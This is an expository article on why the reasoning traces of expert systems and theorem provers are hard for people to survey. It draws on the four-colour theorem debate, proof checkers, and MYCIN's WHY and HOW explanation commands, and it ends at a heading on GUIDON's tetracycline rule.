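# Why rule traces from expert systems and theorem provers are hard to present in human-surveyable form

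## What a machine's reasoning trace is and what it means to survey one

Expert systems and automated theorem provers are programs that reach conclusions by applying explicit rules to explicit statements. An expert system stores practical knowledge of a field, such as medicine, as rules that people wrote down. An automated theorem prover starts from axioms and searches for a proof of a statement in logic or mathematics. Both kinds of program can log every step, so anyone who doubts a conclusion can ask for the steps behind it. But people often cannot follow the log. It may be far too long, or split into such small steps that the argument is hard to find among trivial details. Sometimes readers can see that each step is valid but not why the result holds.

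### Rules, facts and chaining

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes two components at the centre of such programs: a knowledge base, which represents the program's information in symbols, and an inference engine, which works on those symbols. In a rule-based system, the knowledge base consists of facts and if-then rules. Logic programmers call the "then" part of a rule its head and the "if" part its body. *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (Fandinno and Schulz, 2018) defines a fact as a rule with an empty body, so its head holds unconditionally.

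The engine can run the rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts with the facts, finds a rule whose conditions all hold, and adds that rule's conclusion to the facts. It repeats this until it reaches the statement of interest or no rule yields anything new. In backward chaining, it starts with the statement of interest as its goal, finds a rule that would conclude it, and takes that rule's conditions as new goals, working back towards the facts. If a condition fails, the engine backs up and tries another rule. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, worked mainly backward.

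A toy knowledge base about a car shows what such a program records. It has three facts: the headlights stayed on, the car stood outside overnight, and the night was frosty. It has six rules:

1. If the tank is empty, the car will not start.
2. If the starter motor does not turn, the car will not start.
3. If the battery is flat, the starter motor does not turn.
4. If the car stood outside overnight and the battery is old, the battery is flat.
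5. If the headlights stayed on and the car stood outside overnight, the battery is flat.
6. If the night was frosty and the car stood outside overnight, there is ice on the windscreen.

Suppose the goal is "the car will not start" and the engine chains backward, trying the rules in the order of the list.

| Step | Current goal | What the engine does | Outcome | In the justification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
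| 1 | The car will not start | Tries rule 1 | Fails at step 2 | No |
| 2 | The tank is empty | Looks for a fact or a rule | Finds neither | No |
| 3 | The car will not start | Tries rule 2 | Succeeds after step 10 | Yes |
| 4 | The starter motor does not turn | Tries rule 3 | Succeeds after step 10 | Yes |
| 5 | The battery is flat | Tries rule 4 | Fails at step 7 | No |
| 6 | The car stood outside overnight | Looks for a fact | Finds it | No |
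| 7 | The battery is old | Looks for a fact or a rule | Finds neither | No |
| 8 | The battery is flat | Tries rule 5 | Succeeds after step 10 | Yes |
| 9 | The headlights stayed on | Looks for a fact | Finds it | Yes |
| 10 | The car stood outside overnight | Looks for a fact | Finds it | Yes |

These ten steps are the trace, the full record of what the program tried, in order, including failures. The justification is the part of the trace that supports the conclusion. To extract it, a program works back from the conclusion to the rule that established it, then to that rule's conditions, and so on down to the facts. It drops every step it doesn't visit. Five steps remain here: three uses of rules and two facts. Step 6 is dropped even though it succeeded, because it was part of trying rule 4, which failed.

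An explanation is whatever the reader sees. It may be the five steps themselves or a sentence made from them, such as "The car will not start because the headlights stayed on all night and the battery is flat." That sentence is faithful, meaning that what it states corresponds to steps the system used. A sentence blaming the frost would sound just as plausible to most drivers but would be unfaithful, because no step of the justification mentions frost.

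Forward chaining on the same base leaves a different trace. Working down the list, the engine applies rules 5 and 6 on its first pass, rule 3 on its second and rule 2 on its third. The trace contains no query about the tank, but it does include the true but irrelevant conclusion that there is ice on the windscreen. Pruning removes that conclusion and leaves the same three uses of rules as before.

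A mechanic who wants to know why the program did not blame the fuel needs steps 1 and 2, which pruning removed. Neither record includes the reason the program considered the tank before the battery, which is only that somebody typed the rules in that order. Čyras and colleagues report this kind of omission as a major complaint about the first generation of expert systems, whose explanations showed the rules behind a decision but left out the system's goals and its strategy for pursuing them.

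Some failures also belong in the justification. Many logic programs allow a condition of the form "not *c*", which holds when the program cannot establish *c*. If rule 5 had the extra condition "not *the battery is new*", then the failure to establish that the battery is new would be part of the reason for the conclusion, and discarding every failure would remove part of the justification. Fandinno and Schulz describe a type of graph that includes such failures, called an off-line justification. Each statement in the graph has a plus sign if it is true or a minus sign if it is false, and links lead from the head of a rule to the statements in its body, including those marked false.

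### What changes in a theorem prover

A theorem prover has axioms instead of facts about a car, and inference rules instead of rules about batteries. Inference rules are general patterns of valid reasoning. The best known is *modus ponens*, which lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". An inference rule applies to any formulas of the right shape, so the prover nearly always has many possible moves. With 1,000 formulas, it has 499,500 pairs it might try to combine, and each success adds another formula. Many provers use an inference rule called resolution. They assume the theorem is false and look for a contradiction, instead of deriving the theorem directly. If the search succeeds, the program can work back from the last formula to the axioms, as in the car example. Those steps are the proof, and the rest of the trace is not needed for it.

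Showing people the failed steps of a search does not help much. Čyras and colleagues quote a complaint from constraint programming, where programs also search by trial and error, that such a record sounds like "I tried this and then that and hit a dead end". The proof alone is better, but according to the same survey, most theorem provers give no explanation for a statement they have verified, and some of the proofs they do produce take hundreds of lines.

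Proof assistants, theorem provers in which a person supplies the difficult ideas and the program fills in routine steps, are a partial exception, but their output still tends to be hard to read. Paulson (2023) points out in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that a proof assistant reduces everything to primitive logical inferences, so its proofs suffer from excessive detail, whereas human proofs suffer from gaps. The step size, meaning the amount of reasoning that one displayed step covers, is too small for a human reader. Paulson thinks this can be fixed. Two proof languages, Mizar and Isar, are designed for legibility, and Paulson, who has written many readable proofs, concedes that the great majority of formal proofs are not legible.

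### The same justification as a graph and as a tree

A trace's length depends on how it is displayed as well as on its logic. Let *x*₀ = 1, and let each later number be the previous one added to itself, so *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *x*₀, *x*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₁, and so on up to *x*₂₀. A program that computes *x*₂₀ draws 20 conclusions, each using the previous value twice.

A graph of the justification shows each statement once, with lines to the statements it rests on. It has 21 nodes, one for the starting fact and 20 for the conclusions. A tree puts each statement's complete support underneath it, so a statement that is used twice appears twice, along with everything below it. If *T*(*n*) is the number of nodes in the tree for *x*ₙ, then *T*(0) = 1 and *T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1, so *T*(*n*) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. For *n* = 20 that is 2,097,151 nodes, of which 1,048,576 are copies of the statement that *x*₀ = 1.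 At fifty lines to the page, the tree would fill about 42,000 pages, while the graph fits on one page.

The graph and the tree contain the same reasoning. A program produces the tree when it prints a conclusion, indents, prints the reasons, and repeats this for each reason, which is the obvious way to write such a routine. Mathematicians avoid repetition by proving a lemma once and citing it afterwards, and a program can do the same by numbering its lines. But the reader then has to remember line 7 or turn back to it, which is also a burden in a long proof. The choice makes no difference for the car, because no statement in its justification is used twice, so the graph and the tree both have five nodes.

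### The four-colour theorem and Tymoczko's argument

Some justifications are too long for a person to survey, however they are displayed. Philosophers began to consider how to regard them after a computer helped prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ.

The proof of the four-colour theorem assumes that some map needs five colours, takes the smallest such map and derives a contradiction. A set of small arrangements of countries, called configurations, is unavoidable if every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to it, perhaps after swapping some colours. The smallest five-colour map cannot contain a reducible configuration, so an unavoidable set in which every configuration is reducible proves the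 theorem.

A person may be able to check a single configuration. In *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, Wilson works through the Birkhoff diamond, which is four five-sided countries surrounded by a ring of six others. The ring has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend directly to the diamond, and the other fifteen do so after some colours are swapped. But the number of colourings roughly triples with each country added to the ring, and a ring of 14 has 199,291.

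In 1976 Appel and Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, found an unavoidable set and used a computer to show that its members were reducible. Cook, in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, puts the number of configurations at 1,834; Wilson gives 1,936 for the preprint and 1,482 for the published version. The work took about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations.

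In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour theorem (4CT) as a theorem meant changing the concept of proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Proofs traditionally convince, can be surveyed by people, and can be formalised, that is, written out in a system of logic. Tymoczko granted that the four-colour proof convinces and can be formalised, but argued that nobody can survey it, since no one could verify the calculations in a lifetime. "No mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT", he wrote. Mathematicians must instead trust a machine, and that trust depends on empirical matters, such as whether the program has errors and whether the hardware works. Tymoczko therefore considered running the program an experiment, and the theorem the first mathematical proposition known *a posteriori*, meaning that knowledge of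 it depends on experience and not on reasoning alone.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that this was nothing new, because any long calculation by hand rests on the empirical assumption that somebody did it correctly. The four-colour proof supports their point. Besides the computer's part, it contained some 700 pages of detailed working by hand. According to Wilson, Appel's daughter Laurel went through these pages and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. Appel recalled that at an early talk on the proof, listeners over forty distrusted the computer, while younger ones distrusted the 700 pages.

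Paul Teller objected, also in 1980, that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. If a computer uses the same methods of proof as people do, it produces a proof in the old sense, and the possibility of errors raises doubts about whether that proof is correct, not about what a proof is. This answers the claim about the concept of proof but does less to answer the claim about knowledge, because a correct proof that nobody can verify gives nobody a reason to believe the theorem. Dag Prawitz, writing in 2008, accepted that knowledge of the theorem is *a posteriori* but denied that this makes it shaky, since a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

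### Proof checkers

In 2007, Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord answered Tymoczko by separating two jobs that the 1976 programs had combined, finding a proof and checking it. Finding a proof may take enormous custom programs full of shortcuts that no outsider can vouch for. That doesn't matter if the search produces a complete formal proof, because a proof checker can then check it. A proof checker is a small program that does no searching. It takes a finished proof and confirms that each step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a rule of the logic. Given the car justification, it would confirm two facts and three uses of rules, and would never process the part about the tank. One simple, fixed checker can check every proof in its logic, so people need to trust only that program. Arkoudas and Bringsjord concluded that a proof that passes gives a justification not fundamentally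 different from the one a surveyable proof gives, and that it is sensible to call it *a priori*.

Their chief example was a formal proof of the four-colour theorem that Georges Gonthier completed in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq. The problem with the earlier proofs, Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof*, was that they combined a text that readers could reasonably check by inspection with computer code that they could not. Rerunning the code on the same input is weak evidence, since a programmer's mistake will produce the same wrong answer each time. Gonthier began in 2000 by proving that part of the code met its specification. That raised the question of whether the specification was right, and he eventually had to formalise the whole theorem in Coq.

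The reply works well against the fear of bugs in custom-made software. It reduces the role of empirical evidence but does not remove it, because someone must still run the checker on a physical machine and read the result. Whether the knowledge counts as *a priori* then depends on whether relying on a simple, well-understood device differs in kind from relying on one's own memory and pencil. Philosophers can disagree about that even when they agree on every fact about the four-colour proof.

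Gonthier's proof also shows that the length of a text may have little to do with the work of checking it. In the main computation, Gonthier first proves that if a particular testing procedure returns "true" for a configuration, that configuration is reducible. The proof for any single configuration is then a few words that amount to an instruction to apply this result and run the procedure. Coq's logic lets the computation take place without leaving a record in the proof. One of these proofs takes a few seconds to read but covers 20,000,000 cases, too many for anyone to check by hand.

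### Checking and understanding

Secco and Pereira observe that Tymoczko sometimes used "survey" to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean going through it step by step. They suggest a distinction due to O. Bradley Bassler, in which local surveyability is the ability to verify the steps and global surveyability is the ability to grasp that the steps suffice to prove the theorem. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) combine both abilities in their definition, which requires that a rational agent be able to understand, review, grasp and verify the proof as a complete whole.

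Checking and understanding are separate demands. Checking means confirming that each step is valid, while understanding also requires seeing why the conclusion holds and how the steps serve it. The car justification can still be checked if letters replace the statements: A and B, so C; C, so D; D, so E. A reader needs only the rules written in the same letters, and doesn't have to know that the justification concerns a car. Even with the words restored, the justification records only that rule 5 applied. It omits the reason the rule is correct, which is that headlights draw current and a parked car's engine does nothing to replace it.

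People can also believe they understand an argument that would fail a check. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem that any mathematician could follow, based on a clear idea about swapping colours. Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that the proof was wrong, because two swaps that are each harmless can interfere with one another. Kempe's idea became the basis of the eventual proof, so his readers had learned something real about maps, even though his argument did not establish the theorem.

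The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that in the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem "the answer appears as a kind of monstrous coincidence", in a passage that Wilson quotes. Stewart blamed the proof's length, but also its lack of structure, since it gives no hint why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations should exist. A proof checker can confirm that the proof is correct, but it doesn't supply the missing explanation. Cook wrote in 2026 that everyone is satisfied the theorem is true, but that no proof yet lets a reader see why. Appel and Haken thought that nobody might ever know whether a concise and fully comprehensible proof exists.

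People also produce proofs that no individual can survey. Tanswell and Berg cite the classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra whose proof was written by many people and runs to thousands of pages. The mathematicians involved believe the proof contains many errors, all small enough for experts to repair, and most mathematicians accept it anyway. Tanswell and Berg add that many traditional proofs of ordinary length may also fail to explain their theorems. This makes understanding a doubtful test of whether something is a proof, though it is still a good thing to want from one.

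Writing a proof for a machine to check can also help people understand the mathematics. Gonthier expected his work in Coq to test the software and was surprised to find new and elegant mathematics, including what seems to be a new definition of planarity, the property of being drawable on a flat surface without crossings. Because he had to spell out every step, he had to look for symmetries and simplifications that would keep the detail manageable. However, a later reader of the finished Coq file gains much less of this understanding than the person who wrote it.

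Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, prove a stronger result than the four color theorem. They show that reducible configurations, or short cycles that serve the same purpose, occur all over a planar map, in numbers proportional to its size. Their proof uses more than 8,200 configurations, against 633 in a streamlined 1997 proof of the original theorem, and their programs deal with more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods by sorting them into groups. They use a computer wherever the code for a case analysis is simpler to understand than the same analysis by hand. They did not produce a formal proof, partly because the computation is so large that it needs a fast language like C++, and a checker would first need a formal account of that language. They ask people to read and verify the argument and the code, but not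 the run itself. A reader who does so can learn why reductions occur almost everywhere in a map without looking at any of the configurations.

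## MYCIN: explaining a diagnosis by printing its rules

A group at Stanford University developed MYCIN during the 1970s to advise physicians on which antibiotics to give a patient with a bacterial infection, chiefly an infection of the blood. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* counts 200 rules in the original version, and a later editors' note puts the total at almost 500 by 1978. The developers had to work out which rule to show a physician, how to word it, and how much reasoning to include in one answer. Length was not the obstacle it was in the four-colour proof, since the chains of reasoning they published are only a few rules long.

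Physicians needed advice because they often had to choose a drug before they knew which organism was causing an infection. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, explain that a specimen may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but positively identifying the organism takes 24 to 48 hours or more. MYCIN prompted the physician for information about the patient and the early laboratory findings, inferred which organisms might be responsible, and recommended drugs to cover them.

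### What physicians needed, and the RULE command

According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN needed to explain its advice because physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on a consultant's advice and so have to understand the basis for it. The developers wanted explanations in medical terms that a person with no knowledge of programming could follow, which was one of their main reasons for using rules instead of statistics. Davis and colleagues argued that a statistical program could print a disease, a list of symptoms and some probabilities, but that with a long list it might not be clear how each symptom had contributed.

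A later survey supported the developers' view of what physicians wanted. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a consultation program on a scale from −2 to +2. The physicians rated a program's ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis second lowest, at −0.45. The sample probably leaned towards physicians interested in computers, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing. The survey was about consultation programs in general, so it is not evidence that physicians found MYCIN's explanations satisfactory.

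MYCIN's first explanation feature began as a tool for programmers. Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the rule behind each question MYCIN asked, in LISP, the system's programming language. The group then realised that an English version of the rule would partly justify the question to a physician. The first journal article on MYCIN, in 1973, described no more elaborate form of explanation.

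In the same year Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, published a more demanding standard. Gorry wanted a program to give its reasons in terms a physician could understand, and to identify the steps and facts in a deduction so that an expert could correct them. Gorry also wanted users to be able to find out easily what the program knew about a subject. The RULE command fell short of this standard because it displayed one rule, without the chain of goals that had led to it or the source of the facts it used. A physician learned almost nothing from the command if the rule was merely a definition.

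### Turning LISP into English

MYCIN's developers called the "if" part of a rule its premise and the "then" part its action. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues use the example of Rule 009, which concerns an organism from a patient's specimen. One condition is about the organism's gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups, and the other is about its shape (a coccus is a round bacterium).

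| Part of Rule 009 | In LISP | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) | The gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
| Condition 2 | (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS) | The morphology of the organism is coccus |
| Conclusion | (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800) | Strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity is Neisseria |

SAME and CONCLUDE are two of the 60 primitives from which every rule is built. Each primitive has a template with blanks for its arguments. Each medical attribute also has a stored English phrase, such as "the identity of \*", in which the program replaces the asterisk with the name of the organism. To translate a rule, the program goes through its primitives and fills in the blanks. Nobody has to write an explanation for a new rule if it uses the existing primitives.

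Substitution of this kind can produce odd English. The usual pattern would have described a fever as "the febrile of PATIENT-1 is yes", so Shortliffe gave yes-or-no attributes a separate pattern. For another rule, an expert had explained that an organism is probably one of the bacteria usually found where it entered the body, as long as its stain, shape and oxygen needs fit. In MYCIN's translation, the organism and "the members you are considering" must agree on "GRAM MORPH AIR". Shortliffe calls this translation somewhat stilted.

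The explanations are faithful to the program because their English is generated from the code it runs. Shortliffe prints an early version of Rule 037 with no condition about hospitals, while Scott and colleagues print a version that has one. A programmer who added that condition would not have needed to revise the English separately.

The numbers in the rules are certainty factors (CFs), which run from −1 to +1. A CF of 1 means that a statement definitely holds and −1 that it definitely does not. Zero means that there is no evidence, or that the evidence balances. A rule applies only if the CF of each condition is above .2, and then:

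CF of the conclusion = (lowest CF among the conditions) × (CF of the rule)

Suppose an organism is gram-negative with a CF of 1.0, rod-shaped with a CF of .8 and aerobic with a CF of .6. A rule that requires all three and has a CF of .8 supports its conclusion with a CF of .6 × .8 = .48. Because such support is usually partial, MYCIN tries every rule relevant to a goal unless one establishes the answer with certainty. In the car example one successful rule was enough, but a conclusion in MYCIN may rest on several rules that each add some evidence.

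### The history tree

MYCIN chains backward from general goals, such as determining an organism's identity rather than whether it is *E. coli*. It therefore collects all the evidence on one attribute before moving to the next, which keeps its questions grouped by topic. When its rules cannot settle an attribute, it asks the physician. For attributes that laboratories often report, it asks first and then tries the rules.

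The record of all this is the history tree, which is MYCIN's trace. Each node is a goal, together with any question that MYCIN asked and any rules that it tried. The record for each rule shows whether it succeeded and, if not, why it failed. When a rule gives rise to a new goal, the node for that goal goes directly beneath the goal that the rule was serving. Scott and colleagues print a portion of one tree, which contains these four goals:

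| Goal | What MYCIN did | Rule that made it a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of ORGANISM-1 | Asked question 7; tried rules, including 009 (failed) and 003 (succeeded) | None in this portion |
| Gram stain of ORGANISM-1 | Asked question 11; had no rules to try | Rule 009 |
| Category of ORGANISM-1 | Tried rules, including 037 (succeeded) | Rule 003 |
| Whether the infection is hospital-acquired | Asked question 15; had no rules to try | Rule 037 |

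### WHY climbs and HOW descends

Randall Davis, who joined the project after the 1973 article, replaced RULE with WHY, introduced the history tree and added a HOW command. These features became part of TEIRESIAS, a companion program for explaining and correcting systems like MYCIN.

In the dialogue that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN asks in question 15 whether the patient's infection is hospital-acquired, and the physician types WHY. The program goes up one level from the node for that goal to the category of the organism, and retrieves the rule that links the two, Rule 037. It first restates the question in full, because "why" alone is ambiguous, then prints the higher goal and the rule, with the conditions in two groups. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The remaining condition is that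 the patient did *not* acquire the infection in hospital. If this also holds, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. Rule 037 also gives weak evidence (.1) that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which the program prints last because it has no bearing on the category.

To divide the conditions into two groups, the program reads each condition without running it. Running a condition that MYCIN had not yet investigated would start a new search in the middle of the explanation. The program uses the template to identify which argument is the attribute, then checks whether MYCIN has already investigated that attribute.

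When the physician types WHY again, the program repeats the procedure one level higher, moving from the organism's category to its identity, and prints Rule 003. Under this rule, because the blood culture came from a sterile source, an organism that matches a member of its category in certain properties gives strongly suggestive evidence (.9) that it is that member. Further WHYs would continue to the top of the tree.

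HOW works in the opposite direction. Each condition in an answer has a number, and the physician types HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. The program finds the goal concerning oxygen needs and looks for the rules that produced a conclusion about it. Rule 027 gave a certainty factor of .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). The physician then types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain. MYCIN had no rule for that, so it answers "You said so" and refers to question 11.

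A user can repeat HOW to trace the justification of a statement step by step, back to the answers the user typed. WHY shows which goal the program is working on before it reaches a conclusion, information that a finished justification doesn't contain.

The certainty factors in these answers are easy to misread. The .8 in the answer to the first WHY is the CF of Rule 037 itself. One of the rule's conditions, that the organism is facultative, also has a CF of .8. MYCIN's arithmetic therefore limits the CF the rule can give its conclusion to .8 × .8 = .64. A physician could discover this only by asking HOW and doing the multiplication.

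Davis's chapter *Explanation* (1980) contains a variant of the dialogue in which the program does some of the arithmetic. One rule gives .8 in favour of facultative, another gives .2 against it, and the program prints the balance of .6. The chapter also shows that HOW can report planned steps. When asked how it is determining which organisms the treatment should cover, MYCIN lists Rule 162, which it has used, Rule 095, which it is using, and Rule 115, which it will try later.

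### The size of a step

A plain WHY shows only one rule, and some rules are hardly worth showing. Under Rule 140, for example, an organism that is gram-positive and rod-shaped definitely belongs to the category "grampos-rods". A student might want to see that step, but a specialist would waste time working up through several such rules.

Davis let the user choose the step size by putting a number after WHY. The program treats the distance from the current goal to the top of the tree as 10 units, so WHY 4 covers about four tenths of it. In the 1975 report by Davis and colleagues the total is 9, and WHY 3 covers about a third. Each rule on the path contributes a length of

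−log(CF)

and the distance is the sum of these lengths. A definition has a CF of 1 and a length of 0, so the program can pass over it at no cost. The less certain the rule, the longer the step.

In Davis's example, MYCIN asks whether a significant number of organisms grew in the culture. Three rules lead from there to the question of which organisms the treatment should cover, and their CFs are .9, 1.0 and .9. With natural logarithms, their lengths are about .105, 0 and .105, or .21 in total. Davis puts this at roughly two fifths of the way to the top, so WHY 4 compresses the three rules into a single answer, that MYCIN is asking about the number of organisms to determine which organisms to treat. The answer omits the rules and the two goals in between, which were to determine whether the organism is causing significant disease and where in the body the infection is. A physician who can't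 see the connection can use EXPLAIN to expand the answer into full detail, or EXPLAIN 2 to expand it into steps about half as large.

This measure is based on the CF, which reflects how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, not how hard the step is to follow. A rule with a CF of .2 is about fifteen times as long as one with a CF of .9, even if a physician would find both equally obvious. Davis admitted that the formula had no formal justification, since CFs are not probabilities, and that it did not account for what the user already knew. Two rules with the same CF have the same length even when the user is familiar with only one of them. In *Explanation*, Davis defends the measure as a way to ask for more or less detail. Davis and colleagues reported that it was quite useful, but this was the developers' impression, not the result of a test on physicians.

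Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) argued that explanations should offer several levels of detail and suit the user. Wallis's prototype gave each rule and concept a complexity rating, separate from its certainty, and used the ratings to match explanations to the user's expertise.

A single rule can also be too large. Davis and colleagues found that a premise with more than about six conditions becomes unwieldy. Changing the explanation's level of detail cannot split such a rule, because a rule is the smallest unit the program can explain.

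### Asking questions in English

WHY and HOW move up and down from the point that the consultation has reached. For other questions, users can type English to MYCIN's question answerer during or after a session. It uses a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns. The program replaces each word with a standard synonym, uses the patterns to classify the question, and scores the medical attributes the words might refer to. A routine for that type of question then searches the rules or the history tree and fills in a standard answer. If a user asks when MYCIN decides that an organism is a contaminant, the program finds ten rules that reach conclusions on that subject and offers to print them.

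Such simple methods worked fairly well because the vocabulary of infectious disease is small and has few ambiguous words. But the program kept no memory of the conversation, so the user had to name ORGANISM-1 or CULTURE-1 in every question about a case.

The question answerer could also explain why something had *not* happened, because the history tree keeps failed steps. In one example from Scott and colleagues, the user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus for ORGANISM-1. The program looks for rules that could have concluded streptococcus and finds only Rule 033. MYCIN never tried that rule because it requires the organism to be a coccus, and MYCIN had already recorded that condition as false. When the user asks about the shape, the program answers that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

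MYCIN skipped Rule 112 to avoid reasoning in a circle. It was using Rule 021 to identify an organism, and that rule required a prior organism that might have the same identity. To find one, MYCIN tried Rule 005, which required the organism's oxygen needs. Rule 031 could infer those from the organism's category. Rule 112 could infer the category, but only from the organism's identity, which was the original question. MYCIN can print the whole circle on request.

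Other answers are complete but leave the user with a lot of work. When a user asks how MYCIN used the oxygen needs of ORGANISM-1, the program lists three rules that used the fact, five that failed because of it and nine more that would have used it but did not succeed. The answer is faithful, but it is mostly a list of 17 rule numbers, and the user has to call up the text of any that look important. Another user asks whether MYCIN obtained a blood count and learns that only Rule 109 would have needed the result. Rule 109 helps decide whether the organism is a contaminant, which MYCIN never had reason to do. The user has to ask two more questions to learn why Rule 159, one of the rules that depend on that decision, failed. It applies only if a particular bacterium is suspected, and that bacterium was not.

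### Where the design worked

MYCIN's explanations worked best for questions about a single link in the reasoning. Users could ask which rule had prompted a question, where a fact had come from, which rules supported a conclusion, or why a particular rule had not been applied. The answers also helped experts find faults, which Davis demonstrated by removing a rule from MYCIN and running a case. MYCIN named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as the likely organisms, and the expert objected to *Pseudomonas*. The program printed the rule responsible, Rule 184, which applies when the category of the organism is unknown. The expert asked HOW MYCIN had established that, and learned that two rules for finding the category had failed. One of them applied only to infections acquired in hospital, and this patient's was not. After three HOW questions, the expert could see that MYCIN lacked a rule for such cases,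 and began to type one in.

The explanations were weaker where MYCIN did not work by rules. It made much of the final choice of drugs in LISP code that the explanation program could not interpret. This choice weighs the number of drugs against their side effects and the organisms they cover. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from special start-up routines, and a physician who typed WHY then could get a perplexing answer. Davis was tempted to gloss over these problems but ranked accuracy above comprehensibility, because experts could not use a flattering account to find errors.

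WHY also had only one meaning. A physician might want to know why MYCIN was asking something now, or why it was asking that and not something else, and the program could answer neither question. When the Stanford group reviewed MYCIN's poor answers in 1979 and 1980, they found that simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. Anyone reading a rule about hospital infections and *Pseudomonas* might also naturally ask why the rule should be true, but MYCIN did not store the medical reasons needed to answer.

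## GUIDON: the knowledge that MYCIN's rules left out

One of MYCIN's simplest rules, against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, puzzled William Clancey soon after he joined the project in January 1975. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. He wrote an essay about it in April 1975, and he had the same difficulty when he later tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules.

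MYCIN could already translate its rules into English and record its reasoning, so the Stanford group expected the rules to be good teaching material. According to *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, a chapter that draws on a report by Clancey and Bruce Buchanan, they thought only tutoring skills were missing. Clancey supplied those in GUIDON, a program with about 200 rules for conducting a discussion. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* describes how a student acts as the consultant, asks for information about a patient and suggests which organisms may be causing the illness. GUIDON compares the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's and comments on the differences.

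Clancey's *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (1986) describes a session that changed his view of the rules. A student suggested the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis*, citing the patient's age, 34. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. The student's answer was reasonable, because Rule 507 links *Neisseria* with patients between 15 and 55. But the rule has other conditions, which MYCIN had not yet established, and GUIDON could not identify age as the condition that pointed to *Neisseria*.

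Other researchers had already doubted that a list of rules was enough. In August 1978 John Brown, a pioneer of tutoring programs, asked the group what makes a rule "click". GUIDON included notes that a physician had written for some rules, and these partly answered his question. Rule 578 links serious burns with *Pseudomonas*. According to its note, the surface of a burn is sterile at first, bacteria then colonise it, and by the fifth day they have invaded the tissue beneath. A student can learn from this note, but MYCIN doesn't use it, so an error in it wouldn't affect MYCIN's conclusions and might go unnoticed.

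### Three WHYs and the steroids rule

Clancey then studied MYCIN's rules to find out what a teacher would need to add. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 analysis, begins with a patient called J. Smith. MYCIN asks whether Smith is a compromised host, which means a person whose defences against infection are weak. The user types WHY, the command for the rule behind a question, three times and gets three rules:

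- **Rule 343:** If Smith is not a compromised host, then Smith is definitely not immunosuppressed.
- **Rule 395:** If Smith is not immunosuppressed, then Smith has definitely not received corticosteroids.
- **Rule 543:** If the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial and Smith is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1).

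These answers are faithful, and they connect the question to a possible diagnosis. But a student may still wonder what steroids have to do with *E. coli*, or why MYCIN began with a general question about the patient's defences. Asking WHY again doesn't help, because MYCIN then moves up to the rule for choosing a treatment.

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support. Strategy is the plan for which goals and hypotheses to pursue first. Structure is the set of categories that connect a general plan to medical facts. Support is the reason a rule is correct.

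| | Steroids rule | Tetracycline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes | When choosing a drug, consider the reasons for not giving it |
| Structure | Taking steroids is one way to become a compromised host, and compromised hosts get infections from unusual organisms | Age is a factor that concerns the patient, not the infection |
| The rule itself | Steroids suggest *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* or *Pseudomonas* | A young child should not have tetracycline |
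| Support | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection | The drug settles in growing bones and teeth and discolours them |

MYCIN can explain only the knowledge in the third row. Strategy and structure affect what it does but are hidden in the way people wrote the rules, and support is absent.

### How much of the tetracycline rule to explain

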